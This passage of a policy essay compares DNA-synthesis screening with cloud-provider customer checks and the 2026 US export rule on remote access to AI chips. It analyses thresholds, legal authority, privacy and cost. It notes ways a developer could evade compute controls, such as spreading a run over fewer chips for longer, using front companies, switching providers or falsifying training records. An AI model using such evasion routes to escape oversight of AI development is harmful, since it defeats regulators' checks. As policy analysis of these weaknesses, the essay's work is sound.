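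Screening has met little opposition mainly because a supplier examines only people who choose to place an order, and looks mostly at what they ordered. It does not need to know their religion, their friends or what they read. Few people outside laboratories have any reason to buy a gene from a deadly virus, while almost everyone in Xinjiang used electricity or had a relative with a phone. A customer can also usually answer a flag by explaining the project, whereas people on Chicago's list could not change who had been arrested with them years earlier.

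This argument applies only to materials that attackers need and most people do not. Fertiliser can be used in bombs, but so many farmers buy it that a seller can infer very little about a buyer from a sale. A company that rents out computing power may not see what its customer is making.

DNA screening still involves judging people to some extent, because a supplier must decide whether a customer is legitimate. Gammack admits that these decisions can be subjective. A nervous supplier might treat a foreign name or an unfamiliar university as a warning sign, repeating the mistakes of the China Initiative. When officials wrote the 2010 guidance, they rejected a suggestion to let customers appeal against a refusal, because companies already had the right to turn down orders. That made some sense when screening was voluntary. If the law requires every supplier to screen, a scientist refused by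 several suppliers may be unable to buy DNA elsewhere, but S.3741 does not provide an appeal either.

### Trade secrets and customer records

A DNA order can reveal a drug company's next product years before it reaches the market. Encrypted comparison protects most of this information, but an expert who reviews a match normally has to see the sequence. S.3741 would exempt customer information in the shared system from public records requests, but it does not address which other government agencies could use that information.

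Under the 2026 policy, approved screening software will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, which will therefore hold records on some harmless customers. Investigators might later want to use these records in immigration or patent cases, and mission creep usually begins this way. Congress could limit their use to biological threats and require the FBI to delete reports about customers it has cleared. The government could also use the reports to publish how many orders were flagged and how many of those were dangerous, which would finally show how precise screening is.

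### Small companies and poorer countries

Compulsory screening could favour large suppliers, which can spread the cost of experts and lawyers over many more orders. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) argues that uniform standards would have the opposite effect and stop big companies from shaping the rules in their own favour. Free screening software supports this argument, but suppliers would still have to pay someone to investigate matches.

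Customers without a well-known employer face a similar disadvantage. Suppliers often judge legitimacy by a customer's institution and publications, which a new company, an independent researcher or a small laboratory in a poorer country may lack. S.3741's faster checks for established institutions could widen the gap. Delays could do real harm if a laboratory in a poorer country was trying to identify a new outbreak, and it might have no local supplier because so few countries make gene-length DNA.

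The 2010 guidance suggested letting customers without an institution provide references instead. Sentinel Bio is supporting a credential that researchers would earn once and then use to prove their legitimacy to every supplier. This would be much more convenient, but the issuer would hold a central register of researchers and could mistakenly shut any of them out of the whole market. Such a system would need an independent appeals process even more than individual suppliers do.

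## Customer checks for cloud computing

A cloud company knows who is paying and how many chips they use, but it can rent out thousands of chips without knowing what they are used for. A DNA supplier, by contrast, has to read an order to fill it. Some researchers and officials want cloud companies to check who their biggest customers are and tell the government when one of them trains a very powerful AI model. Such a model might help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and early notice would let the government ask how the developer is keeping it safe.

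### Why computing power?

Training an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power. People can copy data and algorithms without anyone noticing, but the most powerful models need tens of thousands of specialised chips, which fill large data centres. The chips and data centres cost so much that many developers rent the chips instead, often from one of a few large companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

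*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed case for using cloud providers as a checkpoint. It proposes that providers protect models from theft, record how much computing customers use, verify who the customers are and roughly what they are doing, and cut off those who break the rules. Banks already do similar work for governments by checking customers' identities to prevent money laundering, as do airlines, which can refuse to let a passenger board.

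Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who helped write the 2024 paper, had already suggested in October 2023 that computing providers check their customers. Later that month, President Biden ordered some checks on foreign customers. The paper worked out what providers could check and argued for also checking American customers who use enough computing to train the most advanced models.

Its main argument is that without cloud providers' records, governments must depend on what AI companies report about themselves. But the records are not fully independent, because several big providers develop AI themselves or have close partnerships with companies that do. Heim and colleagues would therefore count the computing a company does on its own chips as well as what it rents. Governments would also have to inspect the providers, since a provider is unlikely to be strict with a partner it makes money from.

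### What a provider knows without reading the data

Providers already collect a lot of information to bill customers and keep the machines running.

| Information | What it can show | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and payment details | Who the customer is | The customer may be a front for someone else |
| Number and type of chips, and hours of use | How much computing the customer used | The customer may split the work among several providers |
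| How busy the chips are and how much data passes between them | Whether the customer is probably training a model or running a finished one | The customer may disguise the pattern |
| The customer's code and data | What the model is for and how the developer tested it | The provider normally cannot look |

Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, exchanging data in a regular pattern. When a company runs a finished model for the public, the load tends to rise and fall with the number of users. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably tell the two apart, but they list deliberate evasion as an unsolved problem.

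Estimating the amount of computing is easier. Suppose that a customer uses *n* chips for *t* seconds. Each chip can do at most *p* operations a second and works at a fraction *u* of that speed. The total number of operations is

$$C = n \times p \times u \times t$$

The H100, a widely used chip made by the American company Nvidia, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 25,000 of them would take just under four months to do 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that Biden's order used for the largest training runs.

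Only a few companies can afford a run of that size, and most of them are famous, so the run is not a sign that the customer is dangerous. Officials would mainly learn from a report that a powerful model was coming, so that they could ask about safety tests and security. A flag on a DNA order is quite different because it may concern someone who personally intends to kill people.

### The first American rules

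In January 2021, the day before his first term ended, President Trump ordered the Department of Commerce to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. This was the first American order on such checks, and it came in response to foreign hackers who had been renting American servers, launching attacks from them and disappearing before investigators could trace them.

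Biden's order of October 2023 added that providers would have to tell the government when a foreign customer trained an AI model powerful enough to help with serious cyberattacks. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that combined this order and the earlier one. Providers would have collected foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses and phone numbers, and made sure that their foreign resellers did the same.

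The department had not finalised the rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports on training runs, but Trump's 2021 order remained in place.

The proposal's reports on training runs would have covered a few very large customers, while its identity checks would have covered foreign customers who rented even a handful of chips, including any who were using a finished model to plan an attack. A provider would not have known about the plan, but investigators could have found out afterwards who had rented the machines. Neither requirement would have applied to Americans, although the man the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters was American.

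### Renting the chips that China cannot buy

American policy has since concentrated on keeping advanced chips from China. Companies headquartered there could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they appeared to be free to rent them in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), data centres sprang up in China's neighbours to serve these customers, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips.

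The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Department of Commerce that controls exports, tried to stop this with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Companies must obey an interim final rule while the government is still collecting comments on it. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives several reasons for the rule, including the danger that AI could help develop "more effective weapons of mass destruction".

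The rule applies to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in any of 22 countries under an American arms embargo. These countries include Haiti and the Central African Republic as well as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides these companies with more than a set amount of computing power. "Knowing" includes being aware that this is highly probable.

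Suppose that a data centre in Norway wants to buy 2,000 advanced American chips:

1. The seller asks how the data centre checks its customers, and whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls any of them, directly or indirectly.
2. If the data centre will not answer or cannot, the law presumes that the seller knows about a forbidden use. The seller must resolve the doubt or get a licence.
3. If the sale goes ahead without a licence, the seller warns the data centre that it will need permission from BIS before providing a listed company with more than the set amount.
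4. The data centre must keep watching. If a customer's use later crosses the line, the data centre needs a licence even though the chips have not moved.

The checks also cover customers' customers. They apply if a Swiss company rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. They also apply if it merely provides a model to a Chinese company, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). The law firm expects data centres to rewrite their contracts so that they can ask customers about these arrangements.

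Data centres that already provided listed companies with a "significant volume" of computing have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Applying by then is not enough. The rule does not define "significant volume", though WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers that BIS means the same amount as for new sales.

An exemption lets a data centre provide computing for software that only ranks or suggests products, services or content, such as a shop's recommendations, if the seller reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption does not cover software that generates new content.

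The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because BIS thinks buyers there are especially likely to pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports.

### What 12 million means in chips

BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 15,832. The aggregate is the sum for all the chips that listed companies can use:

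$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 757.96$$

A data centre therefore crosses the threshold with its 758th H100. BIS did not express the threshold as a number of chips, but National Law Review calculated the same figure for H100s, and 223 for Nvidia's newer B300s. A rule from the end of the Biden administration, which BIS never enforced, would have let each customer buy more than twice the threshold in a year without a licence.

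Any company training one of the world's largest models would need far more than 758 chips. At 40% of top speed, 757 H100s would take more than ten years to do 10²⁶ operations. If a Chinese company rented a foreign data centre for such a run, somebody would need a licence, unless the company managed to hide who it was.

But the threshold limits how many chips a company can use at once, not how long it can use them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, said it trained its V3 model in late 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or a little under two months. On 757 such chips it would have taken about five months, assuming they worked as efficiently. A company willing to wait could train a model of that size without crossing the threshold. Biden's order counted total operations, so using fewer chips for longer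 would not have helped a company avoid it.

Smaller specialised models are even harder to detect. Biden's order had a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because these might help someone design a pathogen. A hundred H100s could do that much computing in about a month, using only 13% of the amount that the 2026 rule allows.

Running a finished model takes even fewer chips. A single server with eight Nvidia H200s, which have the same score as H100s, amounts to about 1% of the threshold and can run some very capable models that anyone can download. Someone who wanted help from such a model to make a poison could rent the server for an afternoon, and neither BIS nor the companies that scan chatbot conversations would learn of it. So the rule might slow down a listed company that wants to build a dangerous model, but it does almost nothing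 about a person who wants to misuse an existing one.

### Choosing customers by country

The rule selects customers by where their headquarters and owners are, not by how dangerous their conduct is. A Chinese company might need a licence to train a customer service chatbot, while a Japanese cult like Aum Shinrikyo could rent 5,000 chips with no licence required.

This makes some sense for the rule's main purpose, which is to limit the military and intelligence uses of AI by rival states, because a company's headquarters is a reasonable clue to which government can put pressure on it. Losing access to chips is also a much milder consequence than the prison sentences scientists faced under the China Initiative. BIS decides applications case by case, so it can consider what the customer intends to do. But starting with a company's headquarters is the wrong way to guard against catastrophic misuse,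 because a small murderous group could come from anywhere.

It also leaves out data centres inside the United States. Chips that stay in the country have not been exported, so National Law Review concludes that the rule's text does not cover a Chinese company that rents them there. The 2024 proposal would have required American providers to identify that customer.

### Does BIS have the power to do this?

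BIS gets its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control exports of goods, software and technology. Renting computing power to a customer does not obviously export any of these. According to WilmerHale, BIS used to advise that a company providing computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

BIS now argues that when a data centre starts using its chips for a forbidden purpose, the change counts as a transfer, which the law lets it control. The argument is bold if the chips stay in the same building and under the same owner. BIS probably has a stronger legal case for putting conditions on new sales, because American export law has long restricted what buyers may do with sensitive goods.

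There is also a dispute over what earlier rules required. BIS says a 2023 rule already required a licence for exporting chips to a data centre if a company from a listed country used more than half of the data centre's computing power. It told companies that had broken this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims "contestable". In May 2025, BIS described training AI models for Chinese companies as a red flag for possible military or weapons uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A company could reasonably have understood this as a warning rather than a ban.

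Nvidia seems to have taken the 50% limit seriously. *New US rules aim to close loophole* (Tom's Hardware) reports that shortly before the rule came out, Nvidia told data centre operators that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies.

Congress could settle most of the dispute by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*). The act would let BIS control remote access to American technology when its use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). It would also cover foreign customers of data centres inside the United States (Institute for Security and Technology, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*).

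The bill had not become law when BIS issued its rule. BIS had lobbied for the bill, which critics can cite as weak evidence that BIS knew it lacked the power to issue the rule. Agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have. But the government seems to have been divided. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale took as a sign of disagreement between agencies. If a court strikes down the rule and Congress has not acted, Chinese companies will be able to go back to renting.

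### Secrecy and the surveillance of lawful users

A record of someone's computing use can reveal a trade secret. If a company suddenly rents 20,000 chips for three months, a competitor could guess that a new model is coming and roughly how powerful it will be. Some cloud companies already have this information about customers they compete with. The 2026 rule spreads it further, because a chip seller must collect details of how a data centre screens its customers and be ready to give them to BIS.

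Governments could reduce this problem by asking only for what they need, such as the customer's identity and whether its use crossed a threshold. They could also forbid companies from using the information for anything else. Neither measure is technically difficult. But a bank or an airline learns much less about its customers' next products than a cloud company does, so Heim and colleagues' comparison may understate how intrusive the scheme is.

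Checking only the largest customers poses less risk to ordinary people, because almost nobody rents hundreds of chips for private reasons and the provider would not read anyone's files. But the checks could spread to smaller customers, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. If the computing needed for a given model halved every year, a model that takes 25,000 chips today would take about 780 in five years, close to the current threshold, and about 24 in ten. To keep track of who could build it, a government would have to keep lowering the threshold until it covered universities, hospitals and small companies.

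A broad identity check, like the one in the 2024 proposal, would affect small customers immediately. They would mostly have to provide details that people already give when they pay by card. But the check would make it harder for dissidents and journalists to rent a server anonymously, and foreign customers might reasonably worry about what American agencies would do with the records.

### Cost

Checking a very large customer is cheap compared with what the customer pays. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 758 of them cost about $1.1 million a month, so even a $10,000 investigation would add less than 1% to the first month's bill.

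Finding out who belongs in the group could still be expensive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the 2026 rule does not make clear whether a data centre must add together the chips used by separate companies from listed countries. If it must, 100 start-ups with eight chips each would together cross the threshold, although none of them could train a large model. The data centre would have to trace the owners of even its smallest customers and monitor linked data centres too. BIS could avoid most of this expense by counting each group of related companies separately. That would make it easier for a company to evade the threshold by using several front companies, but data centres could concentrate on finding those.

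American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* argues that laws like the Remote Access Security Act would probably hold back AI development in the United States, and that lawmakers should weigh this against the security benefits. Some loss seems likely, since American chip makers would sell less and cloud companies would spend more on lawyers. How much this matters depends on what share of the lost sales would have gone to dangerous users. For rules based on nationality, that share could be very small.

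### Moving to another supplier

Customers can look for a provider that does not make the checks. The 2024 proposal left this option open because it covered American providers and their resellers, but not independent foreign providers. Heim and colleagues consider international agreement essential for this reason. They also warn that foreign governments may hesitate to use American cloud companies that report to the US government.

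The 2026 rule deals with this better because it applies wherever the chips are. A Norwegian data centre that uses American technology has to obey the rule, whatever Norway's own law requires, and few suppliers can match the best American chips. But the United States will have this power only as long as it leads in chips. Each restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy chips made in China, and a developer that owns its chips has no cloud provider to check it.

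A would-be murderer who needs eight chips could rent them from one of many small companies or buy a machine outright. Renting a server to run an existing model carries very little risk for the attacker, unlike ordering dangerous DNA, because the provider has no suspicious order to report.

### Checking the work without seeing it

Confidential computing is one technology that might allow much closer checks without exposing trade secrets. A chip keeps the customer's code and data encrypted so that even the provider cannot read them, and it can sign a statement about which program it ran. A developer could use this statement to prove, for example, that it had run a particular safety test on its model, without giving anyone the model. Heim and colleagues think providers may be able to offer such proofs, but only after more research.

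Another approach is to check the training itself. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a kind of digital fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would keep a full record of the training, and inspectors would compare it with the fingerprints and rerun a few randomly chosen parts to see if they got the same results. They would not need to repeat much of it. If a developer had falsified 5% of the record, the chance that at least one of 60 randomly chosen parts was false would be

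$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%$$

The inspectors could do this inside a secure data centre, so that the developer's secrets never left it. They would still have to trust the chips, which someone with physical access might tamper with. The inspectors could also miss a training run on chips that the developer had not declared.

These methods are promising for large developers, who have reputations to protect and could agree to inspections in return for keeping their secrets. They are much less useful against someone misusing a finished model. The evidence of that person's intentions is in the questions they ask the model, and confidential computing would also hide those questions from the provider.
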